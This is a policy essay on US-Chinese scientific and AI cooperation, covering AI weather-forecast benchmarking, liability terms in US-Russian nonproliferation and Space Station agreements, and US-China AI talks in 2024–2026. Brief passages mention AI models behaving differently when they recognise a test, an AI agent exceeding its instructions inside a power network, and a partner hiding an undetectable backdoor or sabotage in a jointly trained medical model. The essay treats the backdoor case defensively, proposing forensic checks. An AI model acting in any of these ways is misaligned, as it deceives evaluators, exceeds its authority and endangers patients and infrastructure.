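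Huawei released Pangu's weights for non-commercial use, and in 2023 ECMWF began running the model on its own machines and publishing the charts beside its own forecasts. A European institution was therefore testing a Chinese company's product in public every day, and neither had to give the other access to its computers. ECMWF also learned from the newcomers, and in 2025 it began issuing its own operational machine-learning forecasts (ECMWF, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, 2026).

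### Checking a forecast against the next day's weather

A forecast issued on Monday for Tuesday becomes testable on Tuesday. Thousands of thermometers record what happened, and neither the developer nor its rivals can change the result. The usual measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − observation)²).

Anyone with a model's forecast and the thermometer readings can calculate its root-mean-square error (RMSE) and get the same answer. If the model predicts 20, 15 and 10 degrees for three cities and the readings are 21, 13 and 10, the errors are 1, 2 and 0, and the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.3 degrees.

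Testers still have to choose dates that the model did not see in training. *Learning to Advect* (2026), a paper on a new forecasting model, compares several systems on the weather of 2020. That year is a fair test for Pangu, GraphCast and FuXi but not for Aurora, whose training data ran through 2020. The scores below measure how well predicted departures from normal temperature, about 1.5 km above sea level, match the real ones. A score of 1 is perfect.

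| Model | Developer | 3 days ahead | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Google | 0.955 | 0.885 | 0.478 |
| FuXi | Fudan University | 0.952 | 0.880 | 0.552 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.447 |
| Physics model | ECMWF | 0.930 | 0.843 | 0.420 |
| GenCast, one forecast | Google | 0.919 | 0.816 | 0.385 |

At five days the best American and Chinese models are almost level, and both beat the European physics model. This kind of score favours cautious forecasts, which may exaggerate FuXi's large lead at ten days. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A model that picks one town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 10 mm at both, so its squared errors total either 0 or 200, an average of 100. A model that predicts 5 mm for each town is always wrong by 5 mm at both, for a total of 50. Training therefore favours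 the blurred forecast, although neither town will get 5 mm. GenCast probably does badly in the table because a single GenCast forecast keeps its detail. Forecasters normally run dozens and look at the spread.

*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a WMO-backed archive for comparing ten-day forecasts from 11 institutions, including the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Russian Academy of Sciences. Each forecast starts from one of 122 dates in 2024. By July 2026 the archive held 42 sets of forecasts, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

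Beyond day seven, CMA's AI model has the lowest error of all the models compared. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Other AI models weaken weather patterns smaller than about 2,000 km, but CMA's weakens patterns as large as 8,000 km, so its late forecasts resemble an average of many possible outcomes. A government that published only its model's error score could have presented this as a national victory. Because the forecasts were in the archive, rivals could see how smoothing had lowered the error.

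The project also had to decide whose reconstruction of the weather to score forecasts against. A centre's reconstruction tends to share the faults of its own model, which makes that model's forecasts look better than they are. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore score every forecast against reconstructions from five centres, among them NOAA and the Russian academy. American and Russian government scientists are co-authors of the paper, which appeared four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CMA supplied forecasts, but no author lists it as an affiliation.

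Outsiders can run such a test without the developer's help. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tested six released AI models, including Pangu and the Chinese model FengWu, with the same software and starting data. In this case the European forecasts were harder to examine than the Chinese ones, because the testers could not get a continuous archive of forecasts from ECMWF's physics model at the right resolution and so left it out.

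Forecasts of rare events are harder to check than forecasts of ordinary days. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares Pangu, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model with station readings and storm reports where possible. In the deadly 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, only ECMWF's AI model predicted the highest temperature better than the physics model at every range, and no AI model did better on the overnight low. For cyclones coming ashore in the Eastern Hemisphere, all three AI models predicted wind speed worse than the physics model. A model that does well on average can therefore still be dangerously weak in extreme weather, and a hidden fault that appeared only in typhoons might go unnoticed for years.

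### A joint test of short-range forecasts

WMO members have also begun testing AI for nowcasting, or forecasting from minutes to a few hours ahead. WMO's *WIPPS Pilot Project* (2025) describes a pilot running from 2023 to 2026 that compares AI nowcasts and studies how to pass the technology to developing countries. Members contribute staff and computing instead of money. Bouchet names two leaders of the pilot's steering group, David John Gagne of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and Kan Dai of China's National Meteorological Center.

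The Asian part opened in Shenzhen in May 2025 with 13 AI techniques for predicting lightning, rain and radar images (WMO, 2025). Participants include CMA, the NOAA-linked institute CIMSS, Microsoft, and weather services from Hong Kong, South Korea, Vietnam, Thailand and Saudi Arabia (WMO, 2025). Each developer builds its own model and submits forecasts for an agreed area, and the organisers compare them with what happened. *Proposal for the intercomparison and evaluation of nowcasting products* (2025) sets out the terms for the African part, under which contributors agree to use standard formats and share the results.

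This is close to the most cautious design for the lung-cancer pilot, in which the hospitals exchanged only results. But the participants also use one another's measurements. Microsoft's rainfall product for Vietnam and Thailand uses data from China's Fengyun-4 satellite as well as a Japanese one. CIMSS predicts lightning using the Japanese satellite and CMA using a Chinese one, and the organisers check both sets of predictions against the same global lightning records.

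The known results are modest. In September 2025 the steering group reported that AI methods had shown advantages in predicting heavy rain, but illustrated this with a single day in June. The two lightning products are hard to rank directly because they differed in resolution. A final Asian report was due that autumn, and no published ranking is known. *A Regional Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Hourly Precipitation* (2026) reports that the models in Latin America systematically predicted too little heavy rain. Training models to minimize average error is expected to have this effect, which is a serious problem in a system meant to warn of floods.

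More than 70 people attended the pilot's workshop in South Korea in September 2025, including staff from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They discussed releasing code as open source and packaging it so that small weather services can install it easily, according to WMO's *AI-Powered Nowcasting is a game changer for weather prediction and early warnings* (2025).

### China's offers to other states

China also gives forecasting tools directly to other countries. The Shanghai Meteorological Service is deploying MAZU, an AI system that warns cities of dangerous weather, in dozens of developing countries, according to China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026). China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026) reports that forecasters in Papua New Guinea used a Chinese cloud platform with satellite images, a physics-based forecast and an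 AI model called Fengqing when Tropical Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026. Both accounts come from Chinese state media. They are fair evidence that the tools are in use, but not that the warnings were better than those available elsewhere.

A country that runs its weather warnings on a Chinese platform gets useful help, and Beijing gets goodwill and perhaps some influence. American officials could see that as a relative gain for China even though no country's forecasts get worse. The UN wants early-warning systems to cover everyone by the end of 2027, so poorer countries have good reason to accept the first offer they get.

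### The American role in 2025 and 2026

American scientists and companies are still involved in the technical work. In December 2025, NOAA put into service an AI version of its global forecast, based on Google's GraphCast design and trained partly on the European record. NOAA also contributes forecasts to the WMO archive.

The US government's support has been less steady. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but not the WMO. The list also included the UN commission for Asia and the Pacific, which co-sponsors the Typhoon Committee, a group of governments that cooperate on storm forecasts. American and Chinese participants had attended a 2024 workshop connected with the committee's plan to exchange and verify AI forecasts. The committee's *Workshop on AI Applications in Tropical Cyclone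 Analysis and Prediction* (2026), on an April meeting in Shanghai, does not list the United States among the members it names.

Domestic budget decisions may matter more than withdrawals. In 2025 the National Weather Service cut balloon launches at several sites because it lacked staff. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues in *How Trump’s Cuts to FEMA and NWS Are Leaving Communities Defenseless* that such cuts weaken protection at every stage of a storm. They also leave less data to share with other countries. In December 2025 the White House announced a plan to break up the research centre where Gagne works, and in August 2026 federal support ended for NOAA's annual report on the Arctic, according to ABC News' *Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report* (2026).

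The grants rule that Congress has blocked until 11 December is another threat, because under it an American university scientist who joins a WMO comparison with Chinese members could lose a grant.

### How low is the risk?

Weather has long mattered to armed forces. During the Second World War, governments on both sides kept their weather reports secret, and the Allies postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a forecast. Artillery crews still correct for wind, and drone pilots need to know about icing and cloud.

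In June 2025 the US government announced that it would stop distributing microwave images from military weather satellites within days, citing a cybersecurity risk. Hurricane forecasters rely on these images to see a storm's structure through cloud and at night. After protests, the Pentagon reversed the decision in late July.

China restricts who can measure the weather on its territory, and foreign organisations have needed official approval for weather stations since 2007. In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security announced that inspectors had found hundreds of illegal stations with foreign links, some near military sites and some sending readings abroad in real time. The ministry gave few details, so it is hard to tell how many were used for spying and how many were ordinary equipment that lacked a permit. Members of the US Congress have been suspicious of China too, and compared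 a joint weather-balloon project with the Chinese balloon of 2023.

These limits are compatible with the WMO's exchange because they mostly concern finer data. Stations 200 km apart help forecasters on the other side of the world, but they reveal much less about the wind over a particular airfield than a private station beside it does.

Detailed data also have the most commercial value, and a weather service that can sell them has less reason to give them away. Wind farm operators who know when a typhoon will arrive can keep their turbines running longer. Xinhua's *China's weather services power smarter decisions, global cooperation* (2026) reports that one Chinese company's thunderstorm forecasts, updated every six minutes, helped an airline avoid 44 diversions and returns. CMA has also mapped hourly wind and sunshine at a resolution of 1 km to help companies choose sites for power plants.

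The free exchange of weather data is more limited for radar. McGovern and colleagues write that the United States is the only country that publishes quality-controlled radar data on a large scale with nearly complete coverage. AI nowcasting needs this kind of data, so the next improvements may depend on measurements that governments consider commercial or sensitive. Joint work on global forecasts is low-risk, but that is less certain for work on a model that predicts rain over a single city.

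Zhang's proposal in Yicai Global would allow joint AI research on extreme weather and exclude military uses. The partners could promise not to build a special model for bombers, but they could not stop an air force from reading a published forecast or downloading an open model. Any government that enters this field therefore has to accept some military benefit to its rival. It may accept that fairly easily, since its own forces get the same forecast.

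### What another field could copy

The feature of weather forecasting most worth adding to the tests for choosing a field is that its results are easy to check. Officials could ask whether each side can observe the result soon, with its own instruments and without the partner's cooperation. Crop yield forecasts would do fairly well on this test, because satellites from both countries can observe the crops. Disease forecasting ranks high on most lists of candidate fields but would do less well here, because the outcome is a case count and the government that reports the cases may have reasons to report too few. AI safety tests have the further problem that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

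The WMO's two tiers would also suit other subjects. In the AI incident format described earlier, each government could promise to share the date, type and severity of every serious incident, and share technical details only if it chose to, on its own conditions. The governments would not have to settle every hard case before starting. Each could put sensitive material in the second tier, which says only that members "should" share, and remain in the agreement.

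Weather forecasting's use of a third party would be more expensive to copy in other fields. Huawei and Google did not have to trust each other's data because both could use ERA5, a record that ECMWF had spent decades building. A joint project on medical scans has no equivalent and might have to pay a neutral institution to create one. The weather data exchange also benefits from having many members, because a country that pulls out to hurt one rival also hurts its friends. This fits Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less in larger groups.

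Governments cannot recreate weather services' dependence on each other's data in other fields. A weather service that lost foreign readings would produce worse forecasts within days, which would affect the farmers, airlines and navies that use them. By contrast, when the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center ended, American car makers did not lose data they needed every day.

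## Who pays when joint work causes damage

Joint work in some fields can cause damage that people will want compensation for. For example, a nuclear store can leak, or a diagnostic model can miss a cancer. Partners in these fields therefore need to agree on liability, the legal duty to pay for damage. This matters less in weather forecasting, where services do not sue one another over bad forecasts.

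In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators agreed to two very different arrangements for damage caused by joint work. Russia accepted nearly all the risk for work on its weapons and nuclear material. On the International Space Station, each partner agreed to bear its own losses.

### Russia takes the risk

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help Russia destroy weapons and guard what remained. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), signed on 17 June, set the terms. Russia promised not to sue the US government, its contractors or their staff for damage to Russian state property or injury to Russian personnel, except under a contract. If anyone else sued over what Americans had done on official duty, the claim would be "the responsibility of the Russian Federation". These promises would stay in force after the agreement ended.

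Suppose an American contractor's crane drops a missile stage, which destroys a Russian depot worth $3 million and poisons a village's water. Russia could not recover the $3 million. If the villagers won $2 million from the contractor, Russia would have to reimburse the contractor, at least as Washington understood the agreement.

*Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (Brubaker and Spector, 2003) explains why the United States wanted so much protection from liability. If a Russian reactor contaminated American territory, the United States might lose $50 million. If the United States had supplied safety equipment to that reactor, it might be sued for all the damage, wherever it occurred, which could be many billions of dollars. American officials also argued that their help made accidents less likely, so Russia would be accepting a smaller risk than it already had.

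Russian officials often disputed the size of the original risk because they thought their reactors were safe and their nuclear material well guarded. They also objected to paying for faults they had no way to find. In 1995, for example, the United States gave Russia a flawed computer program for tracking nuclear material.

Russia's sharpest complaint was that the 1992 terms would excuse even deliberate damage. The Arms Control Association reported in 2006 that an American official called this a Russian "interpretation". The interpretation was reasonable because the agreement makes no exception for intentional damage, although a lawyer could argue that sabotage would not count as an activity under the agreement.

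### The dispute of 2003 to 2006

Russia obtained softer terms in most later agreements. Two of these, both signed in 1998, were due for renewal in 2003. One covered scientific work on plutonium, and the other created the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which found civilian work for weapons scientists. Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses* reports that the plutonium agreement left out the 1992 terms because it involved no construction.

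The George W. Bush administration refused to renew either agreement without stronger protection. Kucia reported in *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs* that the plutonium agreement had lapsed on 24 July 2003 and that the Nuclear Cities agreement was to expire on 22 September. Existing Nuclear Cities projects could continue, but the US Energy Department would not start new ones.

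The dispute did more harm to a larger agreement from 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The negotiators had postponed the question of liability, and until it was settled, the Energy Department could not start building a plant in Russia to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. The delay also held up a matching plant in South Carolina. Disposal was originally due to start in 2007, but by May 2005 the department did not expect to finish the Russian plant until 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord*.

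A joint committee of American and Russian experts concluded that the impasse had a "significant negative effect" on cooperation (National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*). Negotiators reached a compromise later in 2005, and the governments signed it on 15 September 2006, nearly three years and two months after the first agreement lapsed. At stake were 68 tonnes of plutonium, enough for more than 16,000 weapons, according to *U.S. and Russia Sign Liability Protocol* (2006) from NNSA, the US agency in charge of the work.

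The programme failed even after the two governments settled liability. In 2006 the House of Representatives cut $320 million for the American plant, and the cut's sponsor argued that Moscow had lost interest, the Arms Control Association reported. The plant's estimated cost rose from about $1 billion in 2002 to $4.8 billion when construction began in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plant and Plutonium Disposition*. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and the United States cancelled its plant two years later. Liability explains a delay of about three years, but there is little evidence that it caused the failure.

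### What the compromise changed

Under the 2006 *Protocol to the Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium*, Russia still promised not to sue. It would also defend Americans against other people's claims for nuclear damage from an accident in Russia, and pay any compensation. The new part was a procedure for cases in which Russia believed that an American employee had meant to cause harm:

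1. Russia names the employee in writing, describes what happened and explains why it thinks the act was intentional.
2. The governments have 90 days to reach an understanding. During that time Russia need not pay for the employee's defence.
3. If they fail, the employee loses the protection. The US government and the employee's company keep theirs.

The protection could end before Russia proved intent, but Russia would still have to win its case against the employee. The United States likewise promised not to sue over work on American soil.

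The older terms remained in force alongside the new ones because Russia had agreed in June 2006 to extend the 1992 agreement unchanged. For seven years, it accepted different rules for different programmes. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) records that a replacement came on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. According to Inside Defense, the replacement also had an exception for intentional harm, followed by consultations.

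Companies did not fully trust any of these promises. Contractors under the 1992 agreement tried to leave the most dangerous jobs, such as building railway cars for nuclear weapons, to Russian firms. European consultants withheld safety reports from the Russians who were supposed to use them, for fear of being sued. Such caution was reasonable. Brubaker and Spector point out that if a submarine exploded during dismantling and victims won $500 million from an American contractor, Russia would owe more than the $400 million it expected in American aid that year. It might plead poverty or claim sovereign immunity, a state's protection from lawsuits. The victims had no guaranteed source of money.

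### The Space Station's cross-waiver

The *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) is between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European governments. Under its cross-waiver of liability, each partner promises not to sue the others for damage it suffers in joint work. For example, if a Russian supply craft accidentally hit a Japanese laboratory and did $50 million of damage, some of it to a university's experiment, Japan could not sue Russia for its own losses.

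1. The waiver applies because both the craft and the laboratory were taking part in station work. If a piece of the craft fell on a fishing boat, the waiver would not cover the boat.
2. Japan gives up its claim against Russia, Russia's contractors and their employees, whatever the legal basis.
3. Japan must also have required its contractors and users to give up their claims, so the university cannot sue either. If Japan failed to do this, the waiver does not protect it from claims over the damage that results.
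4. Japan and the university pay for their own repairs, or their insurers do.

The waiver has exceptions. If the Russian operator rammed the laboratory on purpose, Japan could sue for wilful misconduct. An injured astronaut or a dead astronaut's family could also sue. The waiver doesn't cover intellectual property, so Japan could sue a company that copied the laboratory's patented equipment. An existing treaty on space objects still applies to damage to outsiders, and the partners must consult promptly on how to divide the cost.

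The waiver also stops applying when somebody brings a product back to Earth and develops it for another use. For example, it would not protect a company while it turned a drug crystal grown on the station into a medicine for sale.

| | Weapons agreement, 1992 | Space Station, 1998 | Plutonium protocol, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up claims | Russia | Every partner | Both, but only Russia promises to cover outsiders' nuclear claims |
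| Deliberate harm | No exception | Partners can sue | The employee can lose protection after 90 days |
| Claims by outsiders | Russia is responsible | Existing treaty applies; partners consult | Russia pays for nuclear damage from accidents in Russia |

A cross-waiver works well when every partner has something valuable in the same place. Nearly all the property at risk in the weapons work was Russian, so even a fully mutual waiver would have mostly protected Americans. Partners in a joint AI project should therefore compare what each could lose before they assume that identical terms are fair.

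### A joint model that misses cancers abroad

Suppose the American and Chinese hospitals from the lung-cancer pilot release their model openly. A hospital in Portugal uses it, the model misses a tumour on a patient's scan, and the patient starts treatment a year late. A waiver between the two developers would not stop the patient from suing, because the patient never signed it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) bars contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The directive covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Patients must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

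But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper research. The patient's options therefore depend on how the hospital got the model.

| How the model reached the hospital | Whom the patient can sue under the directive |
|---|---|
| The developers gave it away with no commercial purpose, and the hospital ran it unchanged | Probably neither developer |
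| A Spanish company built the free model into a product it sells | The Spanish company |
| The developers supplied it as part of a business | Either developer, or the EU importer |
| A Spanish company substantially altered it and then sold it | The Spanish company, for faults connected with its changes |

Software counts as "open" here only if users are free to run, change and redistribute it, so a licence that bars commercial use would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether published weights are enough if the developers keep the training code and scans private. A developer outside the directive could still face an ordinary negligence claim under Portuguese law, but the patient would then have to prove carelessness.

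To decide whether the model was defective, a court would ask what safety people were entitled to expect, given its instructions and foreseeable uses. A missed tumour does not by itself make the model defective, since radiologists miss tumours too. The COVID-19 model described earlier missed far more infections in the United Kingdom than in China. If the hospitals had seen a gap like that in their own model and still described it as suitable for any adult, the patient would have a much stronger case.

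The patient would normally sue in Portugal, where the injury happened, but collecting the money could be harder. The directive helps by making EU importers liable for foreign manufacturers' products. If nobody in Europe is liable, though, the patient may need an American or Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A state-owned hospital might also claim sovereign immunity.

Suing in the developers' countries is an uncertain alternative. In 1986 an American judge sent claims from the Bhopal gas disaster to the courts of India, where the victims lived. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. China's product quality law covers goods made for sale, so a free model may fall outside it. If the patient lived outside the EU, the law of the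 patient's country could lead to a different result.

A waiver can still affect which developer pays. When two manufacturers are liable for the same injury, EU law lets the patient recover the full amount from either one. Suppose a court awards €300,000 and the patient collects it from the American hospital, which has property in Lisbon. The American hospital could normally ask the Chinese one for a share, but an overly broad waiver might prevent that. The partners would do better to treat patients' claims separately, as the Space Station agreement does, and fix their shares in advance. If they divided the cost by the number of patients each had contributed, 12,000 and 15,000, the American hospital would pay about €133,000 and the Chinese hospital about €167,000.

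### When either partner may have tampered with the model

Suppose the model missed the tumour because one hospital had trained it to ignore tumours of that kind. If both developers are liable as manufacturers, the patient can claim compensation without knowing which one did it. But an exception for wilful misconduct is of little use to the other developer unless it can prove the misconduct.

The Space Station partners faced this difficulty after the crew found a small hole, apparently drilled, in a docked Russian Soyuz craft in August 2018. Russian officials raised the possibility of sabotage, and a Russian state news agency later published an accusation against an American astronaut, which NASA rejected. The Russian space agency is not known to have published its findings.

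Federated learning lets the hospitals keep better evidence. Before each round of averaging, each hospital could calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its update that changes if anyone alters the file. It would sign the fingerprint, send it to the coordinator and keep the full update. After an accident, both hospitals would give their saved updates to a neutral examiner, who would check them against the fingerprints.

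Suppose the model missed 10 percent of small tumours near the chest wall after round 60, but 35 percent after round 61. The examiner could repeat round 61 using one hospital's update at a time. If the miss rate jumped only with the Chinese update, the fault probably entered there. This method also works with secure aggregation, because each hospital keeps its own updates.

Finding the faulty update would not show why it was faulty. Careless labelling could produce the same result as sabotage, and an intruder might have changed the data without the hospital knowing. A partner could also spread the damage over dozens of rounds so that no single update stood out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of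 testing the model on inputs will reveal.

The examiner would probably need the original scans and labels to distinguish carelessness from sabotage, but export rules might keep them in China. The same rules could hurt the Chinese hospital in the Portuguese case. Under the EU directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The hospital could try to rebut this, but the scans it could not send might be its best evidence.

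Under the 2006 protocol, an accusation starts a 90-day consultation without waiting for a court's finding, so the governments can proceed when proof is incomplete. But the protection from lawsuits ends if they still disagree afterwards. A hostile government could make a doubtful accusation, reject every explanation and escape its promise not to sue. For an AI project, it would be safer to end the protection only if the neutral examiner finds credible evidence of tampering.

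### Terms for an AI research agreement

Ordinary research contracts already cover some liability for damage. DESCA, a model agreement that many EU-funded research groups use, caps what partners can claim from one another, except for wilful acts. Each partner remains responsible for the harm it causes to outsiders. These terms are sensible for universities that trust the same courts, but rival governments generally have no court they both trust.

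Proposals for US–Chinese AI work offer less help. The Suzhou delegates' steps for a green lane include a review of each model but no rule on who pays if an approved model injures someone. Siddiqui and colleagues found little overlap between American and Chinese documents on liability, so negotiators cannot assume they start with the same idea of liability.

Rival states developing a medical AI model together could adopt a waiver like the Space Station's, under which partners agree not to claim against each other for damage to their computers and data. The waiver would end when the model leaves the research project. Before release, the states would name an organisation in each market to answer patients' claims and require it to carry insurance. Nuclear law has a similar arrangement in a convention recommended by a joint committee of American and Russian experts, which directs all claims to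 the operator of the nuclear site and to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

Insurance matters because a company may not accept a government's promise. General Electric withdrew from a 1990s project to build reactors in North Korea after members of Congress opposed a US guarantee against nuclear claims. For disasters too large for one country to cover, Brubaker and Spector proposed a pool of 20 to 30 states. Russia would cover a first layer of claims, and each state in the pool would then pay an average of $3.3 million to $5 million for every additional $100 million. A medical pilot would be much smaller and could probably use commercial insurance.

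The partners can also reduce the problem by choosing a project that creates no joint product. When two hospitals exchange only test results, each remains responsible for its own model and patients. Partners that openly release a joint model can face claims in countries where neither has tested it, and they cannot recall the copies if they find a fault.

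## What the US and Chinese governments chose first, 2024 to 2026

Official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments have mostly been about dangers, such as nuclear weapons, misuse and incidents that could cross borders. Health and climate, which the Track II delegates put first, have hardly come up, and the two governments have never agreed to build a joint model. The main steps came at six meetings.

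| Meeting | What they announced on AI | How the two accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on risks | Americans raised China's misuse of AI; Chinese objected to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Hardly at all |
| Busan, October 2025 | No agreement on AI | Xi named AI as a field for cooperation; Trump spoke of selling chips |
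| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks on AI | Chinese spoke of development and governance; Americans of "guardrails" |
| Washington, September 2026 | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | Different names for the technology, and a different deadline |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text | Only Americans reported "minimum guardrails" and a promise on military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

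When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to the talks that their delegations held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that the delegations would not discuss technical collaboration or joint research. So the two governments had chosen to discuss a shared danger and had ruled out working on it together.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them as one part of a broader effort to steady relations, much like the earlier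 talks on climate.

The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans wrote that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wrote that they had taken a stern position on American restrictions and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither delegation had the authority to settle the other's complaint, and they did not meet again under Biden. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, describes what followed as a two-year freeze on direct engagement on AI safety.

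Despite the freeze, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the clearest agreement in the series, and both governments published it in almost the same words, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently.

The statement also required little change from either government. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China has traditionally kept its warheads under tight central control. The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information used to make that decision. If an automated warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile, a president with ten minutes to respond to the false alarm would still formally control the decision.

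### Busan and Beijing

AI nearly disappeared from the agenda at Trump and Xi's first meeting of Trump's second term, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese readout, Xi saw good prospects for cooperation on AI, infectious disease, money laundering, telecom fraud and illegal immigration. Trump instead focused on chips, telling reporters on the flight home that "we did discuss chips" and that the Chinese would be talking to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips (Senate Democrats, *Transcript*, 2025).

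Xi's list included AI and a health subject as separate items, and no official project on AI and disease is known to have followed.

The presidents revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. Days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, which it linked to both promoting AI and governing it better (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly of limits. He told CNBC that the leaders had discussed "guardrails" and that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", Courthouse News reported. But the presidents signed nothing on AI, and The Next Web interpreted Trump's comments on the way home as a signal about procedure more than a policy announcement.

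Trade negotiators on both sides had taken over coordination of the talks, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan CGAIG, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University. The centre thinks this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. It also expected the change to shift the dialogue toward trade matters such as export controls.

Trade officials can keep a channel open, but they do not test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Without such agencies, it says, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". This is harder for the United States because many senior officials leave whenever a new president takes office.

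### Washington: a dialogue and a warning channel

The United States and China held the first AI talks of Trump's presidency in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Neither article gives details of what the officials discussed.

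Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced commitments to both a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Since both texts refer to the "next" exchange, the governments apparently counted New York as the first.

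The two texts also name the subject differently. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, which is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference could matter in the incident channel. An American official who takes "super intelligence incident" literally might report only failures of systems more capable than people, while a Chinese counterpart expects to hear about an ordinary trading program that has crashed a market.

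Trump accepted the channel but showed little enthusiasm for going further. As Xi arrived, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Days after the agreement, Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American AI companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). A warning channel does not slow any company down. A shared rule might make both countries safer, but Trump thought it would hurt the leading country more, which is close to Grieco's worry about relative gains.

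A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, replied that the UN should remain the main channel. The spokesperson described the talks as part of a stable relationship with the US (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What the incident channel leaves undefined

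Berkowitz points out that the governments have not said publicly which incidents call for a message or what the message must contain. It is also unclear who would answer, how fast, and whether a government must report an incident at a private company. The answers matter because having a channel changes what it means when no message arrives.

Tsinghua CISS warns that one country could mistake an AI-related cyber incident for an intentional escalation. For example, American investigators might find software in a US power company's control network and trace it to China. The software could be a Chinese company's AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions, or it could be a deliberate attack.

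American officials might start with a 40 percent belief that the intrusion was deliberate. They might also think that China would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and a false warning after 30 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.66, or about 18 percent.

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.28 / 0.34, or about 82 percent.

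If Chinese officials think the channel is only for incidents that cause physical damage, and so send a warning after just 30 percent of accidents of this sort, the chance of an attack after silence is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.42), or 40 percent. That was the Americans' starting estimate, so silence should not change it. But because the Americans do not know about the Chinese threshold, they still calculate 82 percent. A channel with a vague threshold could therefore make this crisis worse than having no channel would.

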